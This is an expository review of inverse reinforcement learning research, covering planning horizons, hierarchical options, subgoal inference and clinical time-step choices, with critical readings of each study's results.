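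In tests on nine metropolitan areas, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may consider all the paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it, but the differences in accuracy are small and only weak evidence for this. With the most flexible reward model, H = 10 predicted the driver's exact route on 50.3 per cent of car trips, against 50.1 for maximum-entropy IRL and 49.9 for Ramachandran and Amir's rule. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.6, 54.9 and 55.5. The researchers counted differences as statistically significant at p-values up to 0.122, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The form of the reward affected accuracy far more. With a simple weighted sum of road features, H = 10 predicted the exact route on only 45.5 per cent of car trips.

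The horizon H does not reduce the number of choices either. The method starts a new plan from every point on the recorded route, so each junction still counts as a choice, and H affects only how the driver values what lies beyond it.

How far ten steps reach also depends on the map. To save computing time, Barnes and colleagues merged road segments with a single exit into the segments that follow, which cut one test map from about 124,000 nodes to 84,000 with no loss of accuracy. Merging these segments discards no evidence about choices, because the Boltzmann rule gives an only exit a probability of 1 under every reward. But each one would have used up one of the ten steps on the original map, so the same H reaches further on the merged map.

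### Putting the noise into the planning

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) simulates a person who plans imperfectly but carries out each plan exactly. The person can examine only a limited number of situations while searching for a plan, with the limit drawn at random, and may settle for a plan that goes part of the way. The search is noisy but tends to explore situations that look close to the goal. The person searches again only when the plan runs out or something happens that it did not allow for. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the next movement.

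This counts decisions almost correctly. The first few steps can be strong evidence for a particular plan, and once the observer has identified it, the remaining steps add little evidence until the person plans again.

One test used a maze with locked doors, keys and three gems. In one run, the simulated person picked up a key that suggested they wanted the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key needed for the blue one. Eight people watched ten runs and judged which gem the person was after. The replanning model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a version of Bayesian IRL that treated every step as a Boltzmann choice. In the run with the two keys, this version of Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the person had turned back, because undoing earlier steps is not very surprising if every action is noisy.

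Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the two models on larger sets of simulated runs. These are the results three-quarters of the way through each run:

| Task | Replanning model: probability given to the true goal | Replanning model: true goal ranked first | Step-level model: probability given to the true goal | Step-level model: true goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 0.62 | 67% | 0.81 | 86% |
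| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.61 | 74% | 0.42 | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 0.90 | 91% | 0.45 | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 0.87 | 87% | 0.53 | 100% |

In the last three tasks the step-level model picked the right goal slightly more often, but with much lower confidence. Its settings explain at least part of the low confidence. The goal had a reward of 1, the discount was 0.9 per step and the noise parameter β was 1. When the goal is ten steps away, a step towards it is worth only about 0.07 more than a step back, so the model predicts nearly random behaviour and each step provides little evidence about the goal. A larger β would have raised the model's confidence, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the difference comes from modelling commitment and how much from badly scaled noise. The step-level model also had an unusual advantage, because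 it was given the whole run in advance and could concentrate its computation on the states that would occur.

The replanning model had an advantage because it had also generated the less-than-optimal runs. On runs by five people, it ranked the right goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. A later model, in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), keeps the updated plans but puts Boltzmann noise back into individual actions, which allows for people who have a settled plan but sometimes make mistakes in carrying it out.

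### Records coarser than the decisions

Hospital records can have the opposite fault. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but researchers often average the records into blocks of several hours before training a model. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour blocks. Researchers in this area mostly train treatment policies instead of inferring what clinicians value, but a reward learner would start from the same records.

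Averaging can remove the information that prompted a decision. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, simulated a fluctuating measurement and a decision-maker who was more likely to act when recent values were low. When they averaged the measurements over blocks of 20 or 25 steps, the fitted model got the direction of the action's effect wrong. Such an error could reverse the inferred reward. For example, a learner that believes insulin raises blood sugar would infer that a nurse who gives insulin wants blood sugar to be high.

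Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found a related reversal in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin. They looked for cases where a high glucose reading led to more insulin, typically 14 minutes later, or a low reading led to less. Even with one-hour blocks, the reading and the insulin change fell within the same block in more than 70 per cent of these cases. Researchers commonly pair each block's treatment with the previous block's measurements, to avoid using information from after the decision. When the reading and the change share a block, this pairing makes the reading appear to be a result of the change it prompted. Longer blocks also merged more separate adjustments into one apparent decision.

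Frost and colleagues then tested both kinds of miscounting on 30 virtual diabetes patients, whose simulated clinician made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They trained three algorithms on the original decisions, on two-hour and four-hour blocks, and on a version that counted every ten minutes of an unchanged dose as a new decision. The original decisions gave the best results for the two algorithms that try to improve on the clinician. Counting an unchanged dose as many decisions made results somewhat worse, and using blocks made them worse still. With four-hour blocks, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician, and results were up to 60 per cent below those from the original decisions. Yet performance estimates based on the blocked records were 1.5 to 3 times too high.

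The evidence from real sepsis records is less clear. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays and found that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. However, the differences were small, their ranking changed with the training method, and they had to estimate each policy's performance from past patients' records.

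Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions and discounting according to the actual length of each interval. This requires knowing when the decisions happened. An insulin record shows when the dose changed, but a learner given a film of someone tidying a kitchen has to infer where one decision ended and the next began.

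## People who plan in chunks: inferring rewards when the options are hidden

When it is unclear where one decision ended and the next began, a learner can weight every possibility by its probability. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) added this idea to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. The paper assumes that people choose among things they already know how to do, such as taking a taxi, as well as among single steps. A flat model, which allows only for single steps, can mistake a person's habits for preferences.

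### Adding up the plans that fit

In Cundy and Filan's model, the person has a set of options, and each single action counts as an option that ends after one step. Whenever an option ends, the person picks the next one by the Boltzmann rule, using Q(s, o), the value of choosing option o in state s. This value is the reward the person can expect while the option runs plus the value of the state where it ends. The end state's value allows for future mistakes because it assumes the person will keep choosing with the same amount of noise. The longer options run with less noise or none, since people carry out practised skills more reliably than they make plans.

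The observer sees states and actions but not options. Two left turns in a row could be two decisions or one familiar route. The observer therefore lists every sequence of options z that could have produced the record and adds up their probabilities:

P(record | r) = Σ P(record | z) · P(o₁ | s₁, r) · P(o₂ | s₂, r) · …

The sum runs over the sequences z. In each sequence, o₁ is the first option, s₁ is the state in which the person chose it, and P(o₁ | s₁, r) is the Boltzmann probability of that choice under reward r. The terms for later options follow the same pattern. P(record | z) is the probability that carrying out z gives exactly the recorded actions. If neither the options nor the world involves chance, this probability is 1 for sequences that produce the record and 0 for all others.

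In a small example, a driver on the way to a shop turns left or right at each of two junctions. All four routes are equally good, and β is 1. Turning left twice is also the driver's way to work, which they know by heart, so at the first junction they choose among three options: turn left, turn right, or drive the work route. Each has a probability of 1/3. The driver can make two left turns by choosing the work route, with probability 1/3, or by choosing left at each junction separately, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The observer adds these to get a probability of 1/2 for two left turns.

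A flat model expects an indifferent driver to turn left twice only a quarter of the time. To account for a half, it has to add a reward w for the last stretch of that route. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the model needs

σ(w) · σ(w·σ(w)) = 1/2

The first factor is the probability of the second left turn. The other is the probability of the first left turn, and the value of that turn is w times the probability of following it with another left. Solving for w gives about 1.02, so the flat model infers that the driver prefers that street when the driver is actually indifferent. If each minute of driving has a reward of −1, a robot with this learned reward would drive about a minute out of its way to use the street.

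The mistake is hard to detect from the fit. With w = 1.02, the flat model predicts shares of 50, 18, 16 and 16 per cent for the four routes, while the true shares are 50, 17, 17 and 17.

Giving the learner an option that the driver doesn't have causes the opposite error. An indifferent driver with no familiar route turns left twice 25 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the driver knows the work route expects this 50 per cent of the time, so it infers that the driver dislikes the street by about 1.1.

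This is closely related to the duplicates problem. The work route duplicates a path the driver could already take by making two separate turns, and the duplicate raises the probability of that path. In Bobu and colleagues' experiment, the extra routes were on the map, and most people seem to have ignored them. Here the extra option is in the driver's head, and a learner that leaves it out infers the wrong reward. A designer can't tell from the map which case applies.

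### The taxi and the friend's bicycle

Cundy and Filan give the example of a traveller who needs to cross a city. Taxis and walking have worked well for the traveller before, so they consider only those two and take a taxi. They never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, although they can ride one and it might be the fastest way.

A flat model treats the bicycle as an option the traveller rejected, since every step towards borrowing it was physically possible. The taxi was slower, so speed cannot explain the choice, and the model may infer that the traveller enjoys sitting in taxis. An assistant that learned this reward would keep booking taxis for someone who would have been happy to take the bicycle.

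The traveller resembles Freedman and colleagues' shopper, who never saw the cheaper peanuts, except that Cundy and Filan's model keeps the bicycle in the choice set. The traveller can still reach it through single actions, but has to get every one of them right. If fetching the bicycle takes ten such choices and the traveller makes each correctly with a probability of 0.73, they complete the plan without a mistake only 4 per cent of the time. The taxi takes one choice. Because Q includes the effect of later mistakes, even the first step towards the bicycle looks unattractive. The model therefore doesn't need to assume that people dislike the fastest option to explain why they rarely take it.

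### A simulated taxi driver and players of a Wikipedia game

Cundy and Filan tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to a landmark chosen at random. Each move carries a penalty of 1, a failed attempt to pick up or put down the passenger carries a penalty of 10, and a successful delivery earns 20. There is no penalty for entering up to five of the cells, perhaps because they have little traffic or the driver likes them, and the learner has to infer which cells these are. Cundy and Filan count about 6.7 million candidate rewards. That figure matches a count that treats different orderings of the same cells as different rewards, whereas ignoring order leaves 68,406 sets of up to five cells.

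The driver's options were useful but not ideal. Cundy and Filan imagine someone who works next to a landmark and finds it easiest to reach the landmark by driving to work and then going back one cell. A flat model tries to explain the detour by inferring free cells along it. When the model included the driver's options, it continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of observed trips rose to five. The flat model assigned the true reward a lower probability with each extra trip.

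In a harder version, the learner did not know the options. It started with a prior over sets of up to three options, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, for about 700 possible sets. It then moved randomly among combinations of a reward and an option set, visiting each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. After five trips, the learner assigned the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat model assigned it less than 0.03.

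These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. Cundy and Filan generated the trips from the same model the learner used, with the same β, and the prior allowed the driver's real set of options. So a flat model was bound to do worse, and the test could not show whether people plan this way.

Cundy and Filan tested their method on human data from Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible. They assumed that each click gives a player a reward of −1 and reaching the target page gives 20, so the only unknown was the target. The players' options were to navigate to one of the m pages that appeared most often in the training games, such as *United States*, *Europe* and *Earth*. They left out games in which players used the back button, and chose β and m to fit half of the remaining games.

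The best fit had about 150 options. In this model, players were much noisier when choosing among options and single clicks (β = 0.4) than when following an option (β = 3). Cundy and Filan suggest that a typical player knows one or two hundred topics well enough to navigate to them expertly.

They tested both models on the other half of the games. From the first few pages of a game, each model had to choose between the real target and a random page the same number of clicks away. The flat model was right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the model with options 66 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the options raised the margin over chance by about a third.

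This is a real gain in predicting human behaviour, but it has another possible explanation. The options lead to the most visited pages in the training games, so they also give the model information about which pages are popular, which the flat model lacked. A flat model with a small bonus for popular pages might have predicted targets just as well, and Cundy and Filan don't report that comparison. Such a bonus would also have implied that players enjoy reading about the United States, which is the kind of false preference the method should prevent. The experiment couldn't detect such a preference, because the researchers fixed the reward for everything except the target.

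An older method by West and Leskovec, which used hand-built features based largely on the pages' text, predicted targets better than Cundy and Filan's model. That model used only the links and roughly matched a simpler baseline that compared the pages' topics.

### What makes hidden options expensive

Cundy and Filan's procedure builds its list of option sequences step by step. At each point in the record, it finds every option that could have produced the next few actions and adds each one to the end of every sequence that leads up to that point. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the record. For example, a record of 20 actions can be cut into consecutive chunks in 524,288 ways. Cundy and Filan considered dropping improbable sequences while building the list, but warned that this is safe only if the model of the person is very good.

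The list is unnecessary. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) treats a person's current goal, and whether they have just finished with it, as hidden variables in a hierarchical hidden Markov model. If the number of levels and states is fixed, an algorithm from 2001 can do exact inference in such a model in time proportional to the length of the record. Instead of storing whole sequences, the algorithm keeps the probability that each option is currently running and updates these probabilities after each action. The same approach should work for Cundy and Filan's sum, because in their model a choice depends on the current state and not on how the person got there.

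It does not help with finding out which options a person has. The taxi driver has six actions in each of 500 states, so there are 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic rules for choosing actions, and any set of them might be the driver's options. For each set it considers, the learner must also recompute the value of every option under each candidate reward. The taxi experiment was feasible because the prior had reduced the possibilities to about 700. Cundy and Filan say that their approach would not scale to the 150 options of the Wikipedia game.

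### The planner's shortcut, or part of the task

Cundy and Filan treat the hierarchy as part of how a person plans. People use options because planning is hard, and the options can lead them to do things they wouldn't choose with more thought. The reward is for the outcome, and the options have no value of their own. Cundy and Filan contrast this with earlier work by Nakahashi and colleagues, who assumed that the task itself consists of goals and subgoals.

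The two claims can lead to opposite instructions for a robot. If a driver goes past the workplace only because it makes the route easier to plan, a robot taxi should skip it and go straight to the landmark. Picking up the passenger also divides the trip into parts, but the taxi still has to do it. In the kitchen, putting the food in a bowl before it goes into the fridge is part of the task, whereas always walking round the left side of the table may only be a habit.

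*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also models people as planners, but with a different shortcut. They look a limited distance ahead, which depends on the situation, rather than choosing among chunks. The method learns one reward together with several policies, each trained to add up that reward over a different number of steps and estimate the rest. A separate network sets how much weight each policy gets in each state. The horizon can therefore change from one moment to the next, whereas Barnes and colleagues used a single horizon for every driver on every road.

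Kim and colleagues applied this method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. In held-out episodes, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time for pedestrians and 71.8 per cent for drivers, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard method with unlimited foresight. Some of the gain may come from the extra freedom of mixing several policies. The learned reward was consistent with the standard method's, so in this case a better model of planning improved the predictions without changing the inferred preferences much.

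Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, put structure in both places. Their robot watches one to three demonstrations and infers a short computer program that describes the task. The program reads a scene and returns goals, ordered subgoals and constraints, for example that all the utensils should go into the pot upright and in order of size. A planner then chooses an outline of picks and placements, followed by the exact motions. The probability of a demonstration has the same form as in Cundy and Filan's model:

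P(motion | program) = Σ P(motion | outline) · P(outline | program)

The sum runs over the outlines that the demonstrator might have had in mind, and both factors follow Boltzmann rules. There are usually infinitely many outlines, so the researchers approximate the sum. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes candidate programs, so the researchers don't search through all possible ones. The planner scores the candidates, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones.

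On new layouts with new objects, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than the comparison methods' after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The comparison methods also planned with a vision-language model, but they did not test explanations against a planner. The results therefore support the whole system of proposing and checking explanations, but don't isolate the benefit of summing over hidden outlines. The system also produces a program instead of a number for each state, and it can describe tasks only using the operations its planner already has (picking, moving and placing).

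### Rewards that come with their own options

Robotics researchers have been more interested in hierarchy as an aid to learning than as a source of false preferences. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) gives each option its own reward function. Another algorithm finds the options beforehand or the researchers write them by hand, and the demonstrations record which option was running, so the method does not have to infer them.

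The method looks for rewards under which the expert's options could not be improved by a small adjustment. Let J be the expected discounted reward, θ the parameters that control how each option acts and φ the parameters that control when it ends. At a peak of J, small changes to either make no difference to first order:

∂J/∂θ = 0 and ∂J/∂φ = 0

The condition on φ uses evidence that a flat method ignores, because when someone switches from one activity to another is also evidence of what they want. Many rewards satisfy both conditions, including some for which the expert is at a local minimum of J. The method therefore uses second derivatives to pick a combination under which J falls steeply in every direction from the expert, as it should around a local maximum.

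Hwang and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The learner started in the upper left room and had to reach a goal in the corner of the lower right one, and a third of its moves failed. Their method recovered a reward from 50 demonstrations. A new learner trained on that reward found the best behaviour sooner than one trained on either the grid's own reward of −1 per step or a reward from maximum-entropy IRL.

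To test transfer, they moved the goal to random places within the same room and trained learners on a weighted mixture of the grid's reward, which reflected the new goal, and the reward recovered from the old task. The best of the mixtures they tried gave the recovered reward a weight of 0.8, and learners trained on it improved faster. The reward from maximum-entropy IRL made no difference.

The method uses shaping to convert Q into a reward that scores each action by how much better it is than what the option does on average. Where the option may end, the score also includes how much better that option is than the others. This reward guides the learner at every step, which speeds up learning, and its guidance for getting from the upper left room to the lower right one stays useful when the goal moves a few squares. But the guidance depends on where the doorways are, and if they moved, the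 same scores could send the learner into a wall.

Their other experiment used a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill. The researchers wrote two options, one for building up speed in the valley and one for driving to the top, and added random actions to the demonstrations. A program that copied the demonstrations got worse as the noise increased, and sometimes failed to reach the top. Learners using the recovered reward still found the best behaviour. The hill stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested robustness to noise rather than transfer.

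### Guessing the options during training

Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, dropped the requirement that someone label the options. They started from adversarial IRL, in which two networks compete. A discriminator tries to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. The discriminator has the form

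D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the probability that the learner would take the action. When the competition settles down, f can serve as the expert's reward function.

In the version with options, f depends on the state, the action, the current option and the next option. Since the demonstrations contain only states and actions, another network estimates which option was running at each step. The program updates the reward and the learner as if these estimates were correct, then estimates the options again and repeats. The learner tends to stay with its current option, but it can switch at every step, unlike in Cundy and Filan's model.

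Nothing so far makes the options mean anything, and the learner might use a single policy for the whole task and ignore them. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term based on directed information, which favours options that one can identify from the behaviour up to that point. They tested the method on simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and AntPusher, in which a four-legged robot has to push a box aside to enter a room. These are the average final scores over three training runs:

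| | Hopper | Walker | AntPusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,140 | 5,318 | 116 |
| Full method | 3,502 | 4,354 | 114 |
| Without the directed-information term | 1,841 | 3,951 | 82 |
| With an imitation method that recovers no reward | 2,574 | 3,813 | 80 |

The directed-information term clearly helped on Hopper and AntPusher. But the scores measure the learner's performance under the simulator's official reward, in the same environments as the demonstrations. They do not show whether f resembles the demonstrator's reward, and Chen and colleagues did not test f in a new environment. The demonstrators were also programs that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had trained without options, so there was no hidden hierarchy to discover. The options made imitation easier, but that doesn't mean they describe how the demonstrator made decisions.

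A later version does include a transfer test. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) added a variable for the overall task and trained on a mixture of tasks. One set came from people operating a robot in a simulated kitchen, where each task was to do four jobs in a given order, such as moving the kettle and opening the microwave. The new method scored 353, compared with the demonstrators' 400. The 2022 method, which had no information about which task to do, scored 84.

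In a separate environment, the program learned four options, which corresponded to moving up, down, left and right. The researchers then placed it in two new mazes and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. It started with the four options and learned much faster than other algorithms that didn't have them. Because the researchers supplied the reward in the new mazes, the experiment shows that the skills transferred but doesn't test whether the inferred reward would transfer too.

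### Newer methods and the number of chunks

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, describe their approach as "inverse option discovery", because it recovers the rewards behind chunks of behaviour and not the skills themselves. The model has K hidden intentions, each with its own reward. At every step a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of what has happened so far, gives each intention a weight. The person then acts by the Boltzmann rule for whichever intention is active. The probability that intention k was behind a particular action is

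weight of k × probability of the action under k's reward

divided by the sum of the same product over all K intentions. The cost of this calculation grows only in proportion to the length of the record and the number of intentions.

In one test, ten thirsty mice explored a dark maze for seven hours. With K = 3, the method separated looking for water, going home and exploring. It gave held-out behaviour an average log probability of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method. In recordings of people steering a robot arm, the method found four phases, in which the arm approached or left an object, gripped it, carried it, or stayed almost still.

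Recovering the right rewards was harder than finding plausible phases. Sheng and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid where they knew the true rewards. An agent headed for a goal but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. Their method had a smaller error than a single-reward method for the values behind giving up (5.60 against 6.74), but a slightly larger error for the values behind reaching the goal (2.40 against 2.06).

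K, the number of intentions, sets the level of description, and the data did not determine its value. For the robot arm, the fit kept improving up to K = 6, the largest number tested. The reported results use K = 4 because with more intentions the segments became too short to interpret, and some captured only brief adjustments of the gripper. The fit may have kept improving partly because the network receives the current action as input before it assigns the weights, and having more intentions makes it easier to match one to that action.

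Murphy describes a similar problem with endings. If nothing constrains when goals end, a model can make every step a separate goal, or treat the whole record as one goal that never ends. To prevent this, the designer has to add, for example, a minimum duration, a penalty for each new decision, or a prior over segment lengths. With a prior that favours two-second segments, the model will tend to find reaches and grasps in a kitchen recording, and with one that favours two-minute segments, it will tend to find activities such as putting the leftovers away.

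Another solution is to record the options as well. *SPLASH!* (2025) gives demonstrators a fixed menu of ready-made behaviours and records which one they choose, then learns a reward from comparisons between stretches of play. In a capture-the-flag game, this reproduced the players' overall strategy with fewer demonstrations than recording low-level actions did. Researchers don't have to guess the options, provided the menu contains the choices that players would have made without it. The method can't be used on existing recordings or on people going about their day.

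## Subgoals: explaining behaviour by a sequence of rewards

Options describe how a person plans, and the reward stays the same from start to finish. A learner can also explain structured behaviour by letting the reward change. Somebody who fetches a lid from the counter on the way to the fridge may want first to get the lid and then to store the food, and the learner can fit a separate reward to each part of the walk. Sheng and colleagues take this approach with hidden intentions. The difficulty is that a learner can explain any behaviour if it uses enough rewards in a row.

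### A detour on the way to the fridge

Suppose a person can walk to the fridge directly or by way of one of ten spots in the kitchen, each of which adds four steps. Each step has a reward of −1. The person goes by way of the counter, which is one of the ten spots.

Perhaps they had a single goal and made a mistake. They wanted only to reach the fridge, and happened to take a worse route. If they choose among the eleven routes by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probability of going past the counter is

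exp(−4) / (1 + 10·exp(−4)) ≈ 0.0155

Or perhaps they had two goals, first to get something from the counter and then to go to the fridge, and took the shortest route to each. The observed walk then has a probability of 1, about 65 times as high as under the previous explanation.

However, the learner also has to say which spot was the subgoal, and before the walk it had no reason to single out the counter. If it gives a probability p to there being a subgoal and spreads it evenly over the ten spots, the odds in favour of a deliberate stop at the counter are

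(p/10) / ((1 − p) × 0.0155)

The odds are about 6.5 to 1 with p = 0.5, but 0.7 to 1 with p = 0.1, which makes a mistake slightly more likely. A second walk past the counter multiplies the odds by 65 again, raising them to about 46 to 1 even with p = 0.1. Assuming more noise lowers the odds. At β = 0.5 the Boltzmann rule predicts more wandering, so the first walk gives odds of only 1.7 to 1 with p = 0.5.

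With no prior, a learner can make every step a separate goal, as Murphy warned. Here it could list every floor tile the person stepped on as a goal, which gives the whole walk, stumbles included, the maximum probability of 1. But a robot following this list would retrace the person's footsteps and repeat the stumbles, and the list would be useless in a kitchen with a different layout.

### Letting the number of subgoals grow

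Michini and How's Bayesian nonparametric IRL builds such a prior into the model without fixing the number of subgoals in advance. According to *Can Co-robots Learn to Teach?* (2016), the method sorts the recorded state-action pairs into groups and explains each group by a reward that is positive at one point, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else.

The prior on the groups is a Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from a picture of customers who arrive one by one and either join an occupied table, with a preference for full ones, or start a new one. For one pair out of N, the prior probabilities are

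existing subgoal k: n / (N − 1 + α)

new subgoal: α / (N − 1 + α)

where n is the number of other pairs already assigned to subgoal k. The learner multiplies these by the probability of the recorded action under each subgoal. A new subgoal therefore has to explain an action much better than the popular ones do.

The constant α sets how readily new subgoals appear. For a record of 100 actions, the expected number of subgoals under the prior is about 1.5 at α = 0.1, 5 at α = 1 and 24 at α = 10. Choosing α therefore partly determines the level of description, although strong evidence can override the prior.

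*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) points out that the original model makes no assumption about the order of the recorded pairs. Shuffling the recording would not change the result. In the kitchen, the model could find that the counter and the fridge were both subgoals, but not that the person went to the counter first. The 2018 paper builds on the same framework to model subgoals in time as well as space.

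### How people read a detour

People make similar inferences when they watch someone work. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed in 2009 that a model that runs planning in reverse can accurately predict the goals people attribute to others. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) extended the approach to subgoals.

They recruited 29 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them paths through a warehouse with three delivery points and nine items in three rows. Each job had a destination and one or more lists of one to three items, and the worker followed one list on each delivery. Workers could also pick up extra items, but only if this added no steps, so a worker who passed an item had not necessarily come for it. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and judged how many lists there were and what was on them.

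The researchers' model assumes that workers plan almost perfectly, and uses a Chinese restaurant process as its prior on the number of different lists. They compared its probability for each list with the share of participants who chose that list, and did the same for three simpler models:

| Model | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.973 |
| Same model, but each path considered separately | 0.644 |
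| Every item on a path counts as a subgoal | 0.495 |
| Each list scored by the share of paths that contain it | 0.267 |

The third model is close to the learner that names every floor tile, and people don't reason that way. In one job, all eight paths included a detour to item 5 and also passed other items, and participants concluded that only item 5 was on the list. In another job, every path was a shortest route to the destination, so there were no detours to learn from. Participants still worked out that there were two lists, with item 1 on one and item 3 on the other, because the workers passed those items too often for coincidence.

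The correlation of 0.973 is probably partly due to easy cases. Each job has 63 possible lists, and people and the model could agree in rejecting most of them, though the simpler models had the same advantage. The participants had also learned the rules in a training phase, so they knew that lists existed and how long they could be. The experiment shows that people who already expect subgoals weigh detours and coincidences much as a Bayesian would, but it does not show how many subgoals they would infer from everyday behaviour, such as a stranger working in a kitchen.

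Nakahashi and colleagues then gave the learned lists to a simulated helper, which used the start of a worker's path to predict an item the worker needed and fetch it. With only a few earlier paths to learn from, this helper did almost as well as one given the true lists. Helpers using the simpler models did worse, and their results depended more on which paths they were given.

### Finding subgoals in the motion

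Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, looked for subgoals in the way things move. Important events in a physical task, such as touching an object, often come with a change in motion. Their method, hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, has four steps:

1. Find the moments in each demonstration when the motion changes character. The method approximates the motion by simple linear rules, each of which predicts the next state from the current one, and marks a transition wherever a different rule takes over.
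2. Pool the transitions from all the demonstrations and cluster those that occur at similar places and times. Each cluster is a subgoal.
3. Add a memory to the state, which records the subgoals reached so far. A subgoal counts only if the one before it has already been ticked off.
4. Run maximum-entropy IRL on the enlarged state, so that the reward can depend on the stage of the task.

The clustering in step 2 uses the same logic as the repeated walks past the counter. One change of motion may be a stumble, but a change at the same place in several demonstrations probably has a reason.

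The memory is necessary because an agent may need to act differently in the same situation at different stages. Krishnan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two goals on either side of a narrow passage. The agent gets a reward at the second goal only after visiting the first. The right direction in the passage therefore depends on where the agent has been, and a policy based only on the agent's position cannot choose correctly both times. Putting a reward at each goal does not solve the problem, because those rewards do not enforce the order.

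Recording the whole history would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. But with k subgoals in a fixed order, the memory needs only k + 1 values, one for each possible number of subgoals reached, from 0 to k.

The main test used a simulated car that had to pull forward and then reverse into a space between two obstacles, with random errors in its steering. The method found two intermediate subgoals from five demonstrations, which corresponded to positioning the car and turning it to the right angle for reversing. A learner trained on the resulting reward reached an 80 per cent success rate in 32 per cent fewer time steps than one trained on a reward from maximum-entropy IRL. After 1,250 attempts, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the other learner. Their best success rates during training were nearly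 equal, at 97 and 95 per cent, so the subgoals mostly made learning faster.

The gap was much larger when the researchers hid the car's speed from the learner. Position and angle alone don't show whether the car is pulling forward or backing in. The learner with subgoals made up for the missing information with its memory, and after 2,000 attempts it succeeded 86 per cent of the time, while the comparison succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

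Most of this benefit seems to come from the subgoals and the memory, and less from the rewards learned for each stage. Krishnan and colleagues also tried a reward that measured only the distance to the next subgoal. With the speed hidden, the best success rate with this reward was 93 per cent, compared with 96 for the full method and 44 for ordinary IRL. The learned rewards did help the car improve sooner.

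The method does badly when changes of motion have little to do with aims. In a simulated pinball game, every bounce off an obstacle starts a new pattern of motion, so the method found too many subgoals. In a maze with only one route to the exit, ordinary IRL already revealed the route, and the added subgoals made learning 60 per cent slower. The method could also miss a subgoal when someone's aim changes but their motion doesn't, as when a person walking towards a shelf decides halfway across the room to fetch a lid from it.

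### The surgical robot

The group later developed this approach into sequential windowed inverse reinforcement learning, or SWIRL. It keeps a cluster only if every demonstration has a transition in it, and it can learn from states alone when nobody has recorded the actions. In that version, the reward for each segment is

R(s) = −(s − μ)ᵀ C (s − μ)

Here μ is the centre of the next subgoal, and C is calculated from how much each feature varied during that segment of the demonstrations. The less a feature varied, the more heavily the reward penalises deviations from μ in that feature. The penalty on a tool's height can therefore be heavy while the robot is grasping and lighter later.

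The researchers tested SWIRL on a da Vinci surgical robot. In one task, the robot had to grasp the loose side of a sheet of gauze, lift it and pull it flat. From 15 demonstrations, SWIRL found four segments: reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning. The score was the total unevenness of the gauze over the task, so numbers nearer zero are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Trial and error alone, 100 attempts | −8,210 |
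| Imitating the demonstrations as a whole | −7,591 |
| Imitating each segment separately | −3,516 |
| Full SWIRL, with 100 further attempts | −3,110 |

Neither of the first two methods ever grasped the gauze. About nine tenths of SWIRL's advantage over plain imitation came from cutting the task into segments, before any learning from the segment rewards. Those rewards were also not enough by themselves, since SWIRL succeeded only in the first two steps when it started without imitation.

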